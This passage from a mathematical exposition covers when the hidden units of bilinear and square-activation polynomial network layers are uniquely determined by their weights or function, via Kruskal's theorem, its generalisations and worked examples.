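Suppose another layer with five hidden units has the same weight tensor, and call its output vectors p′_a. If four of these were linearly dependent, some nonzero u would be orthogonal to all four, and T_u would have rank at most one, which we have just ruled out. So any four of the p′_a are independent, and this layer also has ten directions in which only two units remain. The rank of T_u is the same for both layers, so these must be the same ten directions.

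Each output vector is orthogonal to six of the ten directions, because six of the ten triples include it. Those six directions lie in a hyperplane (a subspace with one dimension less than the whole space). Only five hyperplanes contain six or more of the ten directions, and they are the ones orthogonal to p₁, …, p₅. The p′_a therefore equal the p_a up to order and scale.

Once the output vectors are known, the eigenvalue method recovers the input vectors. Outputs 3 and 4 contain only units 3, 4 and 5. The layer has four inputs, so the input vectors of these three units are independent, and two outputs are enough to recover them. Outputs 1 and 2 give the input vectors of units 1, 2 and 5 in the same way.

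The general argument shows where the number 2r + 2 comes from. A suitable u makes k_P − 1 units drop out, which leaves r − k_P + 1 and a rank no higher than that. If no units drop out and r is at least as large as k_W and k_V, the rank is at least k_W + k_V − r. To tell the two situations apart by their ranks, we need

k_W + k_V − r > r − k_P + 1

Since both sides are whole numbers, this rearranges to 2r + 2 ≤ k_P + k_W + k_V.

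Kruskal used a result he called the permutation lemma instead of counting hyperplanes. *Kruskal's Theorem* (Landsberg, 2009) restates the lemma in geometric terms. Take two sets of r vectors in a space of dimension c, where no two vectors of the first set are parallel and the second set spans the space. Suppose that every hyperplane containing at least c − 1 vectors of the second set contains at least as many vectors of the first. Then the sets are equal up to order and scale. The proof extends this comparison from hyperplanes to subspaces of lower and lower dimension, down to lines, where it implies that the two sets point in the same directions. In Kruskal's theorem, the sets are the output vectors of the two layers, and comparing ranks shows that the assumption about hyperplanes holds.

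Rhodes's proof, which does not use the lemma, multiplies the tensor by matrices that eliminate a few chosen units, until the remaining units have independent vectors in two of the three roles. It then applies the eigenvalue argument to what is left and proceeds by induction on r.

### Units with proportional vectors

If unit 2 of the five-unit layer instead has w₂ = (1, 0, 0, 0), the same as w₁, it computes x₁x₃ rather than x₂x₃. Then k_W is 1, and the k-ranks add up to 9, short of the required 12.

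The decomposition is not unique. Unit 1 adds x₁x₂ to the first output, and unit 2 adds x₁x₃ to the second. We can replace them with a unit that computes x₁(x₂ + x₃) and has output vector (1, 0, 0, 0), and another that computes x₁x₃ and has output vector (−1, 1, 0, 0). The extra x₁x₃ cancels in the first output and the other outputs don't change, so the weight tensor and the function stay the same.

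This is the same ambiguity as in matrix factorisation, and it also arises if two units share v_a or p_a. A trained layer in which two units have learned the same input direction therefore has no unique decomposition, whatever its width.

Kruskal's condition also fails in milder cases, where it is less clear that anything is wrong. If three of the w_a lie in a plane, k_W is at most 2, and the condition then requires both k_P and k_V to equal r. But k_V can't exceed n, so it can't equal r when there are more hidden units than inputs. One such triple among a thousand units makes the theorem inapplicable to the entire layer, because k-rank depends only on the size of the smallest linearly dependent subset.

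### The largest width for generic weights

Random weights almost never produce such coincidences. For almost all choices of r vectors in d dimensions, the k-rank is the smaller of r and d. Take a layer with d inputs and d outputs and at least d hidden units. All three k-ranks are then d, and Kruskal's condition becomes 2r + 2 ≤ 3d, or

r ≤ (3d − 2)/2

For 4 inputs and 4 outputs, this allows up to 5 hidden units. For 512 of each it allows 767, and for 768 of each it allows 1,151. The TinyStories model and Shazeer's layers each have 2,048 hidden units, well above these limits.

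The number of outputs matters less than the number of inputs, since there are two sets of input vectors and only one set of output vectors. With m outputs, where m ≤ n ≤ r, the limit is

r ≤ n + (m − 2)/2

so every two additional outputs allow one more hidden unit. With more outputs than inputs the limit continues to rise, but only up to r = 2n − 2. At that point the output vectors are all independent and further outputs don't increase k_P.

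Kruskal's condition is sufficient for uniqueness but not necessary. Domanov and De Lathauwer give the example of generic 4 × 5 × 6 tensors, for which Kruskal's bound guarantees uniqueness up to 6 terms, while a bound based on computer calculations reaches 9. But Derksen has shown that the inequality can't be weakened without using more information about the vectors than their k-ranks, because there are tensors whose k-ranks add up to 2r + 1, one less than required, and whose decomposition is not unique.

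The k-rank is also hard to compute. Finding it from its definition takes combinatorial time, and a fast general method is unlikely to exist, because deciding whether the k-rank of a list of vectors is at most a given number is NP-hard.

### Conditions that replace k-ranks

Lovitz and Petrov (2021), in *A generalization of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition*, replace the k-ranks with ordinary ranks, but they ask for an inequality for every group of units. For a set S of hidden units, let d_P(S), d_W(S) and d_V(S) be the ordinary ranks of their output vectors and their two kinds of input vectors. If

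2|S| + 2 ≤ d_P(S) + d_W(S) + d_V(S)

for every set S of at least two units, the decomposition is unique. Kruskal's condition implies all of these inequalities, so the new theorem includes the old one.

For a pair of units, the inequality requires all three ranks to be 2, so the two units can't have parallel w_a, parallel v_a or parallel p_a. For three units, the ranks have to add up to at least 8. Three w_a can now lie in a plane, as long as the same units have linearly independent v_a and linearly independent p_a, because 2 + 3 + 3 = 8.

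If the v_a of the three units also lie in a plane, the sum is only 7 and the condition fails. This time the decomposition is not unique, because the three matrices w_a ⊗ v_a are effectively 2 × 2 matrices, and the space they span contains infinitely many matrices of rank one, which can serve as alternative units.

Lovitz and Petrov give an example that shows how much the change can matter. Written as a layer, with all coefficients equal to 1, it is

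y₁ = x₁²

y₂ = x₂² + g

y₃ = x₃² + g

y₄ = x₄²

where g = (x₂ + x₄)(x₁ + x₄). The five w_a are the coordinate vectors and (0, 1, 0, 1), which lies in the plane of the second and fourth coordinate vectors. The v_a and the p_a have similar coincidences, so every k-rank is 2. Their sum is 6, half of what Kruskal requires. But the new condition holds for all 26 sets of two or more units. For all five units together, the ranks are 4, 4 and 4, and 12 is just enough. The weight tensor therefore has only one decomposition into five terms.

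The proof subtracts one decomposition from another and doesn't use the permutation lemma. If two sets of r units have the same weight tensor, the subtraction gives 2r rank-one tensors that add up to zero. Lovitz and Petrov show that when the vectors in these tensors have large enough ranks, the tensors split into two groups whose spans have only zero in common, so each group sums to zero. Repeating the split leads to groups of two, with one term from each decomposition, and the two terms in a group must be equal.

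Another generalisation works with the matrices w_a ⊗ v_a directly. Gubkin (2021), in *On unique tensor rank decomposition of 3-tensors*, answers a question from Lovitz and Petrov by proving that two conditions together are sufficient. One is that no two output vectors are parallel. The other is that for all coefficients α_a,

rank(Σ α_a w_a ⊗ v_a) ≥ min(s, r − d_P + 2)

where s is the number of nonzero coefficients and d_P is the ordinary rank of all the output vectors.

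When the output vectors are linearly independent, which requires at least as many outputs as hidden units, the right-hand side is never more than 2. The condition then says that no combination of two or more of the matrices w_a ⊗ v_a has rank one. Equivalently, the only rank-one combinations of the output slices are multiples of the individual matrices w_a ⊗ v_a. Gubkin shows that in this case the condition is necessary as well as sufficient.

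For generic weights, conditions of this kind cover wider layers than Kruskal's bound does. They are hard to check for particular weights because the coefficients can take any values. Lovitz and Petrov know of no efficient algorithm for checking them and think one is unlikely to exist.

### Computing the units and certifying that they are unique

Kruskal's theorem guarantees that only one decomposition exists but doesn't give a practical way to find it. In 2014 Bhaskara and colleagues offered $100 for settling whether an efficient algorithm exists. Domanov and De Lathauwer published an algorithm around the same time, but its running time is polynomial only if a certain parameter stays bounded.

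Bhargava and colleagues turned the argument with the ten directions into an algorithm with an explicit running time. It searches for the output combinations of lowest rank, reconstructs the output vectors from them and finishes with the eigenvalue method. The running time is (m + 2n) to a power proportional to

k = 2r + 2 − (the largest sum of two k-ranks)

For generic weights with d inputs and d outputs, and r ≥ d, this is k = 2(r − d) + 2. With as many hidden units as inputs, k is 2, and each additional unit raises it by 2. For 768 inputs and 1,151 hidden units, k is 768, which is far too large for the algorithm to be practical. The algorithm is efficient only slightly beyond the range of the eigenvalue method, but even the smallest extension of that range had been an open problem.

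Taveira Blomenhofer and Lovitz (2026), in *Border rank=rank for Kruskal tensors and a Kruskal's theorem for skew decompositions*, give a reason this approach gets stuck. An algorithm of this type implicitly computes the dimension of the set of low-rank combinations, and they prove that computing such dimensions is NP-hard in general.

The same paper answers a different question, whether a narrower layer could come arbitrarily close to a weight tensor without ever reaching it. For some tensors this is possible. Consider a layer with three units, two of which write x₁x₂ and x₂x₁ to the first output while the third writes x₁² to the second. Its weight tensor has rank three. (The function needs only two units, because the outputs don't distinguish x₁x₂ from x₂x₁.) Now take a layer with just two units:

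- (x₁ + εx₂)², with output vector (1/ε, 1)
- x₁², with output vector (−1/ε, 0)

As ε shrinks, its weight tensor approaches that of the three-unit layer, while its output weights grow without limit. Taveira Blomenhofer and Lovitz prove that this can't happen to a tensor that satisfies Kruskal's condition or misses it by one. A layer with fewer hidden units therefore can't compute such a tensor exactly or approximate it arbitrarily closely.

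*Polynomial-time Tensor Decomposition under the Kruskal Condition and the Lovitz–Petrov Generalization* (September 2026) solves the problem from 2014 with an algorithm that finds the decomposition in polynomial time whenever Lovitz and Petrov's condition holds. This includes every case where Kruskal's condition holds.

The paper also points out that the Lovitz–Petrov condition, unlike Kruskal's, can be checked in polynomial time, although Lovitz and Petrov thought that checking it would take about as much computation as checking Kruskal's. One way to avoid trying all of the roughly 2^r subsets of r units is to use the fact that the sum of the three ranks minus 2|S| is a submodular function of S. This means that adding a unit to a set never increases the function by more than adding the same unit to a smaller set contained in it. Efficient algorithms can find the minimum of such a function,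 and the condition holds if the minimum over all sets of at least two units is 2 or more.

For a trained layer, this is more useful than a statement about almost all weights, because anyone with the weights can check the condition directly. If it holds, it proves that no other r units have the same weight tensor, without assuming that training avoided the exceptional set.

However, the new condition doesn't allow wider layers. When S contains all the hidden units, the three ranks can add up to at most m + 2n, so r can be at most (m + 2n − 2)/2. With as many outputs as inputs, this is the same limit of (3d − 2)/2 that Kruskal's theorem gives for generic weights. Shazeer's layer would need ranks that add up to 4,098, but with 768 inputs and 768 outputs their sum can't exceed 2,304.

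## A layer whose hidden units are squares

When w_a and v_a are equal in every hidden unit, each unit computes a square and the layer computes

y = Σ p_a (w_a·x)²

When the hidden units are squares, the layer's weight tensor is Σ p_a ⊗ w_a ⊗ w_a. Swapping the two input indices doesn't change this tensor, so it equals the function tensor, which is what the outputs determine. The previous section's uniqueness theorems for the weight tensor therefore apply directly to the function tensor.

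*Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks*, by Usevich and colleagues, states that the weights are unique, up to reordering the units and rescaling them (multiplying w_a by c and dividing p_a by c²), exactly when the tensor has only one decomposition into r terms of the form p ⊗ w ⊗ w. Algebraic geometers call such a decomposition a simultaneous Waring decomposition, because it writes several polynomials as combinations of powers of the same linear forms. Comon, Qi and Usevich (2016) use this name in *Identifiability of an X-rank decomposition of polynomial maps*.

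This only compares the layer with other layers of squares. If products are allowed too, a layer with two or more square units is never identified. If S₁ and S₂ are two of the squares, then S₁ − S₂ and S₁ − 4S₂ are both differences of squares, so each factors into two linear projections and could be a hidden unit of a bilinear layer. Giving these units the output vectors (4p₁ + p₂)/3 and −(p₁ + p₂)/3 reproduces p₁S₁ + p₂S₂ exactly. The results below therefore apply only when the units are known to be squares, for example because the architecture forces W and V to be equal. In the rest of this section, "identified" means identified among layers of squares.

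### Two outputs can be enough

The running example of Usevich and colleagues has three inputs, two hidden units and two outputs. It is identified whenever P is invertible and w₁ and w₂ are linearly independent, which is true for almost all weights. Suppose someone knows only that a layer of this shape computes

y₁ = x₁² + x₂² + 2x₃² + 2x₁x₃ − 2x₂x₃

y₂ = x₁² + 2x₂² + 3x₃² + 2x₁x₃ − 4x₂x₃

To find the units, look for combinations y₂ − t y₁ that are a multiple of a single square. Such a combination has a matrix of rank one, so every 2 × 2 determinant inside the matrix is zero. The coefficients of x₁², x₂² and x₁x₂ in y₂ − t y₁ are 1 − t, 2 − t and 0, which gives (1 − t)(2 − t) = 0. Trying both solutions,

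y₂ − y₁ = x₂² − 2x₂x₃ + x₃² = (x₂ − x₃)²

y₂ − 2y₁ = −(x₁² + 2x₁x₃ + x₃²) = −(x₁ + x₃)²

So the units are (x₁ + x₃)² and (x₂ − x₃)², with output vectors (1, 1) and (1, 2). Any two squares that compute y₁ and y₂ must leave a single square at two values of t. Only t = 1 and t = 2 leave a single square, so the two squares must be the ones above.

With y₁ alone, we could have rotated the two units by any angle, but a rotation changes y₂, where the second square counts double.

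Two outputs are still enough for a unique decomposition when there are as many hidden units as inputs. According to *Generic identifiability of pairs of ternary forms* (2021), a general pair of quadratic forms has only one simultaneous diagonalisation, which is a way to write both as combinations of the same n squares. The diagonalisation is unique exactly when the n values of t that make T₂ − tT₁ singular are distinct. For a layer of squares, these values are the ratios p_2a/p_1a, the same eigenvalues used to recover the units from the weight tensor.

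That statement is about complex numbers, and over the real numbers a pair may have no such decomposition. For y₁ = x₁² − x₂² and y₂ = 2x₁x₂, the determinant of T₂ − tT₁ is −t² − 1, which is never zero for real t, so no two real squares compute both outputs. This can't happen if a layer of n real squares computes the function, because the roots are then the ratios of its output weights, which are real. More generally, Comon and colleagues point out that generic uniqueness over the complex numbers implies it over the real numbers, as long as r is smaller than the number of terms that a generic function needs.

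### More hidden units than inputs

Since k_V equals k_W for squares, Kruskal's condition becomes

2r + 2 ≤ k_P + 2k_W

Usevich and colleagues prove a version for units that compute any power s of a projection:

s ≥ (2r − k_P)/(k_W − 1)

Setting s = 2 and rearranging gives the condition for squares. For almost all weights, k_P is the smaller of m and r, and k_W is the smaller of n and r. If there are at least two hidden units and no more of them than inputs, the condition then asks only for two outputs. If r is at least as large as n and m, it becomes

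r ≤ n + m/2 − 1

and with d inputs and d outputs this is r ≤ (3d − 2)/2. The limit is the same as for generic weight tensors in the previous section, but here it guarantees that the function determines the units.

The five-unit layer from that section illustrates the difference. If we turn its units into squares, it computes

y₁ = x₁² + q

y₂ = x₂² + q

y₃ = x₃² + q

y₄ = x₄² + q

where q = (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄)². All the k-ranks are 4, and 4 + 2 × 4 = 12 is just enough for five units. A square unit has only n + m − 1 adjustable numbers after rescaling, because it has one input vector instead of two. The layer of squares therefore has 5 × 7 = 35 instead of 50, which is fewer than the 40 independent entries of its function tensor, and its function does identify the units.

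With one output, k_P is at most 1, so the condition would require 2r + 1 ≤ 2k_W, which is impossible because k_W can't exceed r. The condition should fail here, since rotations give such a layer infinitely many alternative decompositions. *The Alexander-Hirschowitz theorem for neurovarieties* (Massarenti and Mella, 2025) restates that classical theorem in terms of one-output layers whose units compute a power of a projection. For almost every combination of power, number of inputs and number of units, the set of functions such a layer can compute has the dimension expected from counting weights. The exceptions are four isolated cases with third or fourth powers and one infinite family, squares with n ≥ 3 inputs and between 2 and n − 1 units.

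If a trained layer of squares satisfies the condition of Lovitz and Petrov, its function determines its hidden units. Someone without the weights could then recover the units by measuring the function tensor and decomposing it with the algorithm from September 2026.

### How wide a layer of squares can be

The squares of linear projections lie in the space of quadratic forms, which has dimension n(n + 1)/2. If a layer has more hidden units than that, some combination Σ c_a (w_a·x)² is zero, where not all the c_a are zero. Adding c_a q to each p_a, for any fixed vector q, then leaves the function unchanged. With two inputs, for example, the limit is three, and the four squares x₁², x₂², (x₁ + x₂)² and (x₁ − x₂)² satisfy

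2x₁² + 2x₂² − (x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)² = 0

Usevich and colleagues therefore give r ≤ n(n + 1)/2 as a necessary condition, for any number of outputs.

A layer at this limit isn't identified either if n is at least 2. If its squares are independent, they span all quadratic forms, so any other n(n + 1)/2 independent squares would do equally well. Counting dimensions rules out slightly narrower layers too. Squares form an n-dimensional set within the quadratic forms, and the layer's squares span an r-dimensional subspace. For generic weights, the intersection has dimension r + n − n(n + 1)/2 when this number is positive. One of these dimensions is rescaling. If there are two or more, the subspace contains infinitely many squares that aren't multiples of each other, and the layer could use some of those instead. So for generic weights, the layer can be identified only if r is at most n(n − 1)/2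 + 1.

Domanov and De Lathauwer come close to this from the other side. Tensors of the form Σ p_a ⊗ w_a ⊗ w_a have a long history in psychometrics and signal processing, where the decomposition is called INDSCAL, and they prove three bounds under which it is generically unique. Written for layers, with an example of each, the bounds are:

| Shape | Unique for almost all weights if | Inputs, outputs | Kruskal's limit | New limit | Limit from counting |
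|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 ≤ n < r ≤ m | r ≤ n(n − 1)/2 | 8, 28 | 14 | 28 | 28 |
| 2 ≤ n ≤ m ≤ r | r ≤ ½(2n + 2m + 1 − √(8n + 8m + 1)) | 8, 20 | 14 | 21 | 26 |
| 2 ≤ m ≤ n ≤ r | r ≤ ½(3n + m − 1 − √((n − m)² + 6n + 2m − 3)) | 768, 768 | 1,151 | 1,496 | 147,744 |

The last column gives the largest r for which the r(n + m − 1) free parameters don't exceed the m × n(n + 1)/2 independent entries of the function tensor, so wider layers can't be identified.

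The example with 8 inputs and 20 outputs comes from Domanov and De Lathauwer. The square root is √225 = 15, so the bound is ½(57 − 15) = 21. An earlier condition, checked by computer on a random example, reached 20. For small layers, the new bounds can be worse than Kruskal's. With four inputs and four outputs, they allow four units, while Kruskal's theorem allows five.

With many outputs relative to inputs, the theorems settle almost every case. For 8 inputs and 28 outputs, they reach exactly the limit from counting. For 768 inputs and 768 outputs, they cover nearly two hidden units per input, while the limit from counting is 192 per input. Proofs of uniqueness for wider layers often start by showing that the set of functions has the expected dimension. *Non-defectivity of Segre-Veronese varieties* (2024) lists the cases in which one of the degrees is 1 or 2 as the ones still missing from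 a complete classification. A layer of squares is one of these cases, with degree 1 in the output vectors and degree 2 in the input vectors.

Theorems about generic tensors without symmetric slices can't fill this gap. For example, Domanov and De Lathauwer prove that a generic 8 × 8 × 49 tensor with 49 terms has a unique decomposition. A layer of 49 squares with 8 inputs and 49 outputs has a tensor of this size, but the layer is never identified, because the space of quadratic forms in 8 variables has only 36 dimensions. Comon and colleagues object on these grounds to a bound from the literature on system identification. The bound was derived by applying a uniqueness condition for unstructured tensors to a structured one, and a model with polynomials of degree two can satisfy it without being identifiable.

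### Stacked layers of squares

A second layer can take the outputs of the first as its inputs, square projections of them, and so compute polynomials of degree four. The output matrix of the first layer and the input matrix of the second are always multiplied together, so the function can determine at most their product. With that product as a single matrix, a stack has the form

y = W₃(W₂(W₁x)²)²

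where the squares act entry by entry, and deeper stacks continue in the same way. Any two neighbouring matrices, together with the squares between them, make up a layer of the kind discussed so far. Call this a block.

If one block has infinitely many alternatives, so does the whole stack. The main theorem of Usevich and colleagues, which they call the localisation theorem, is a converse. If each block has only finitely many alternatives for almost all weights, up to reordering and rescaling, then so does the whole stack. For this test, a block's number of inputs is taken to be the width of the narrowest layer at or before its input, because information that has passed through 32 numbers can't vary in more than 32 independent ways, even if a later layer spreads it over 500.

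The proof uses the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the output polynomials' coefficients with respect to the weights. Almost all weights have finitely many alternatives exactly when this matrix has the largest rank that rescaling permits, which is the number of weights minus the number of hidden units. If one choice of weights gives this rank, almost all choices do. Usevich and colleagues can therefore add one layer at a time, choosing weights for the earlier layers that make the next block behave like a single layer with fewer inputs.

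For squares, the theorem covers any stack whose widths never increase and whose last layer has at least two outputs, such as one with widths 768, 512, 256 and 10. Each block then has no more hidden units than inputs, so two outputs are enough for uniqueness. The theorem settled a conjecture from earlier work. With one final output, uniqueness fails in the last block for the usual reason, and therefore in the whole stack.

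Layers can also widen again after a bottleneck. If the narrowest layer has 32 units, Kruskal's condition allows later hidden layers of up to 62 units. The bounds of Domanov and De Lathauwer raise this limit to 32 × 31/2 = 496.

Usevich and colleagues show that a block with biases is identified for almost all weights if the same is true of the block with one more input, one more hidden unit and no biases. Biases need more care here than in a single layer because an extra unit has to carry the constant 1 through the stack, and some of its weights are fixed at 0 or 1. Matrices with such fixed entries have measure zero among all matrices of their size, so a theorem that holds for almost all matrices could still fail for every one of these.

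### Finitely many alternatives or none

A Jacobian of full rank rules out continuous families of alternatives, but it doesn't rule out isolated ones. For a single layer, Kruskal's theorem does rule those out. For stacks, Usevich and colleagues only conjecture that almost all weights are unique under the assumptions of their theorem, and they give an example in which every block is unique but the stack isn't. The function is

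y₁ = (x₁² + x₂²)²

y₂ = (x₁² − x₂²)²

One stack computes x₁² and x₂² in its first layer, then squares their sum and their difference to get y₁ = (x₁² + x₂²)² and y₂ = (x₁² − x₂²)². Another stack computes (x₁ + x₂)² and (x₁ − x₂)² in its first layer. Half their sum is x₁² + x₂² and half their difference is 2x₁x₂, so its second layer can compute (x₁² + x₂²)² and (2x₁x₂)². The first of these is y₁, and the first minus the second is y₂.

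The weight matrices in both stacks are all 2 × 2 and invertible, so every block is unique. But no reordering or rescaling turns one stack into the other, because neither x₁ nor x₂ is a multiple of x₁ + x₂ or x₁ − x₂. If a block is unique, it can't change while the rest of the stack stays fixed, but here all three matrices change at once. The weights are very special, so the example doesn't contradict the conjecture, but it means that checking a trained stack block by block can't prove that its weights are unique.

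The two stacks agree because of the identity

(x₁² + x₂²)² = (x₁² − x₂²)² + (2x₁x₂)²

which also generates Pythagorean triples such as 3, 4, 5. It is a linear relation between the squares of three polynomials, no two of which are proportional. A theorem of Newman and Slater excludes such relations for high powers. Kohn, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Independence of Polynomial Compositions and Identifiability of Deep Neural Networks*, quote it as follows: if k polynomials are nonzero and no two are proportional, their s-th powers are linearly independent whenever s > k(k − 2). For three polynomials this covers fourth powers and above. For squares it covers only two polynomials.

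Uniqueness follows from linear independence by a short argument. If two stacks compute the same function, subtracting one from the other gives a linear relation between powers of the polynomials that enter their last hidden layers. If powers of non-proportional polynomials are independent, the terms can cancel only when each polynomial in one stack is a constant multiple of a polynomial in the other. The last hidden layers then match up to reordering and rescaling, and the same argument applies to the layer before. With D units in each last hidden layer, the relation involves up to 2D polynomials, so the theorem requires s > 4D(D − 1), which means at least ninth powers even for D = 2.

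Massarenti and Mella prove uniqueness for almost all weights at much lower powers, provided there are at least two outputs and the power in each hidden layer is at least one less than twice its width. Usevich and colleagues had shown under the same bound that there are finitely many alternatives. But the bound requires at least cubes for a hidden layer with two units, so it still excludes stacks of squares.

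The new results of Kohn and colleagues are about activation functions that are generic polynomials rather than a single power. Shahverdi, Marchetti and Kohn (2025) had proved in *Learning on a Razor's Edge* that, for these functions, almost all weights have finitely many alternatives if the degree is extremely high. Kohn and colleagues conjecture that generic polynomials of high enough degree turn distinct nonconstant polynomials into linearly independent ones. A version of this would imply that weights are unique up to reordering unless a unit is inactive or duplicates another. That would be more useful for a trained network than a result about almost all weights, because one can check for inactive and duplicate units directly. They prove it for networks with one hidden layer of width D if the degree is at least 7D², which again excludes squares.

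### Skip connections

Squares do become unique in a stack with skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Dahlgren, Marchetti and Kohn (2026), in *Polynomial Residual Networks are Generically Identifiable*, study networks in which every layer has the same width and computes

f_l = (W_l f_{l−1})² + f_{l−1}

starting from f₀ = x. They prove that for almost all weights, the function determines every W_l up to the signs of its rows, for any depth and width. Even reordering and rescaling are no longer possible, since each square goes straight to its own coordinate with a fixed weight of 1.

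The proof for squares is short. In one coordinate of the last layer, let p be the projection that the network squares and u the term that the skip connection adds. If another network has p′ and u′ and computes the same function, then

(p − p′)(p + p′) = u′ − u

For almost all weights, p has the largest degree possible at that depth, R, while p′, u and u′ have degree at most R. The degree-2R terms of p² and p′² must cancel, so the leading parts of p and p′ agree up to sign, and one of the two factors on the left has degree R. If the other factor were nonzero, it would have degree at least one, because no polynomial in these networks has a constant term. The left side would then have degree at least R + 1, but the right side has degree at most R. So the other factor is zero, which gives p′ = ±p and u′ = u. Because the coordinates of f_{l−1} are linearly independent, this determines the row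 of weights up to sign, and the argument continues with the previous layer.

The exceptions are weights for which the highest-degree part of some unit vanishes. For example, suppose the first layer adds α²x₁² to the second coordinate, the second layer adds β²x₁² to it, and neither layer uses that coordinate for anything else. The function then depends only on α² + β², so all pairs (α, β) on a circle around the origin give the same function.

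A transformer also has skip connections, but its layers mix the hidden units through an output matrix and usually have more hidden units than inputs, so the theorem doesn't cover them. In a single layer y = x + P(Wx)², the skip connection doesn't help, because it adds only the linear term x and leaves the quadratic part of the function unchanged.

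## A layer whose hidden units are products

Consider a layer with three inputs, two outputs and two hidden units that computes

y₁ = (x₁ − x₃)(x₁ + x₃) = x₁² − x₃²

y₂ = (x₂ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃) = x₂² − x₃²

Each unit writes to its own output. The two w_a are linearly independent, as are the two v_a and the two p_a, so the weight tensor has only one decomposition into two terms. But y₁ − y₂ = x₁² − x₂² is also a product, (x₁ − x₂)(x₁ + x₂), so another layer could compute x₁² − x₂² and x₂² − x₃² with its two units and add them to get y₁. A third layer could compute x₁² − x₃² and x₁² − x₂² and subtract the second from the first to get y₂.

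No other pair of units works. Since the outputs are linearly independent, two units that compute them must each be a combination αy₁ + βy₂. The matrix of such a combination is diagonal with entries α, β and −(α + β). A product of two projections has a matrix of rank at most two, so one of these entries must be zero. This leaves only the three products above, and any two of them can serve as the hidden units.

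### Why uniqueness of the weight tensor is not enough

The outputs determine only the symmetric part of each slice of the weight tensor, leaving the m·n(n − 1)/2 independent numbers in the antisymmetric parts free. A uniqueness theorem for the weight tensor rules out other units that give the same tensor, but a layer with different antisymmetric parts can compute the same function. The three layers above have different weight tensors with the same symmetric parts, and each tensor has a unique decomposition.

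Conversely, if the function determines a layer's r hidden units up to trivial changes, so does the weight tensor, because any r units with the same tensor compute the same function.

For squares, we could apply Kruskal's theorem to the function tensor directly. For products this doesn't work. Each unit contributes p_a ⊗ S_a to the function tensor, where

S_a = ½(w_a v_aᵀ + v_a w_aᵀ)

is the symmetric form of what Pearce and colleagues call the unit's interaction matrix. Unless w_a and v_a are parallel, S_a has rank two and takes two squares to write. Both squares have the output vector p_a, so the matrix of output vectors has parallel columns and its k-rank is one. Kruskal's theorem needs at least two, so it never applies, whatever the weights are.

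The decomposition into squares really isn't unique, even for a single unit:

x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)² = ¼(2x₁ + ½x₂)² − ¼(2x₁ − ½x₂)²

The second version only doubles w and halves v, which is a trivial change. The product x₁x₂, like any single hidden unit, factors into two linear projections in only one way, up to scale and order. Using the eigenvectors of the matrix S_a to write it as a difference of two squares gives the factors.

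So it makes more sense to ask whether the terms p_a ⊗ S_a are unique than whether the squares are. If no other r terms of this form add up to the function tensor, the function determines the hidden units.

### Combinations of units that are themselves products

The layer at the start of this section isn't identified, because a combination of its two units is a third product. The same problem arises whenever a combination of two or more of the S_a, with nonzero coefficients, is a product S′. Then S′ can replace any one of the units in the combination, and adjusting the output vectors restores the function. Domanov and De Lathauwer (2018), in *On Uniqueness and Computation of the Decomposition of a Tensor*, list a similar necessary condition for uniqueness in a more general class of decompositions. Their condition also requires that no two output vectors be parallel.

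Two units with the same w are a special case, since their sum is also a product.

If the output vectors are linearly independent, which requires at least as many outputs as hidden units, the condition is also sufficient. The output slices then span the same space as the S_a. Another layer with r units must also span this space, so its products lie in it. If the only products there are multiples of the S_a, the other layer must use the same units.

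With three inputs and two hidden units, there is almost always a third product, however many outputs the layer has. The determinant of sS₁ + tS₂ is a cubic polynomial in s and t. It is zero at s = 0 and at t = 0, where only one unit remains, and for almost all weights it is zero at one other ratio of s to t. The third product also has real factors, which can be seen geometrically. In the example, when x₃ = 1, the first unit is zero on the lines x₁ = ±1 and the second on the lines x₂ = ±1. These lines meet at the four corners of a square, and x₁² − x₂² is zero on the square's two diagonals. In general, the lines of the two units meet at four points, and the third product is zero on the remaining pair of lines through those points.

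Counting parameters would not have revealed that the decomposition is not unique. With two outputs, the two units have 12 free parameters after accounting for rescaling, and the function tensor has 12 independent entries. As these equal counts suggest, the layer has finitely many decompositions, but it has three rather than one.

### At most half as many hidden units as inputs

With enough inputs, the eigenvalue method works for products too. Let F₁ and F₂ be the function tensor's slices for two outputs:

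F₁ = Σ p_1a S_a and F₂ = Σ p_2a S_a

Assume first that n = 2r, that the 2r vectors w₁, v₁, …, w_r, v_r are linearly independent, and that no p_1a is zero. Put these vectors into the columns of a matrix U, keeping the two vectors of each unit next to each other. Then F₁ = UB₁Uᵀ and F₂ = UB₂Uᵀ, where B₁ and B₂ consist of 2 × 2 blocks along the diagonal. The block of B₁ for unit a is

```
   0       p_1a/2
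 p_1a/2      0
```

and the block of B₂ has p_2a in place of p_1a. Multiplying one block by the inverse of the other gives p_2a/p_1a times the 2 × 2 identity matrix. So

F₂F₁⁻¹ = U(B₂B₁⁻¹)U⁻¹

has each ratio p_2a/p_1a as an eigenvalue, and each eigenvalue occurs twice. If the ratios are all different, the eigenvectors for one ratio form a plane, the one spanned by w_a and v_a.

A plane contains many pairs of vectors, so we still have to find the right pair. Let Π_a be the matrix that leaves every vector in plane a unchanged and maps the other planes to zero. Since the columns of S_a lie in plane a, multiplying F₁ by Π_a removes all the other units:

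Π_a F₁ = p_1a S_a

Factoring this matrix gives w_a and v_a up to scale and order.

For example, suppose someone knows only that a layer with four inputs and two hidden units computes

y₁ = x₁x₂ + 2x₁x₃ + x₃x₄

y₂ = 2x₁x₂ + 5x₁x₃ + 3x₃x₄

The matrix F₂F₁⁻¹ is

```
 2   0   0   1
 0   2   0   0
 0  -1   3   0
 0   0   0   3
```

The eigenvalues of F₂F₁⁻¹ are 2 and 3, twice each. The eigenspace for 2 is spanned by (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and the eigenspace for 3 by (0, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 1). Because there are only two distinct eigenvalues, Π₁ = 3I − F₂F₁⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix. Π₁F₁ is the matrix of x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ = x₁(x₂ + x₃). The rest of y₁ is x₁x₃ + x₃x₄ = x₃(x₁ + x₄). So the units are x₁(x₂ + x₃), with output vector (1, 2), and x₃(x₁ + x₄), with output vector (1, 3).

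The same steps prove that no layer with r units and different products computes the function. F₁ has rank 2r, and r products can reach this rank only if their 2r input vectors are independent and every weight to output 1 is nonzero. The argument therefore applies to any layer with r units that computes the function. Its ratios must be the eigenvalues of F₂F₁⁻¹ and its planes must be the same eigenspaces, so its products are the same up to scale.

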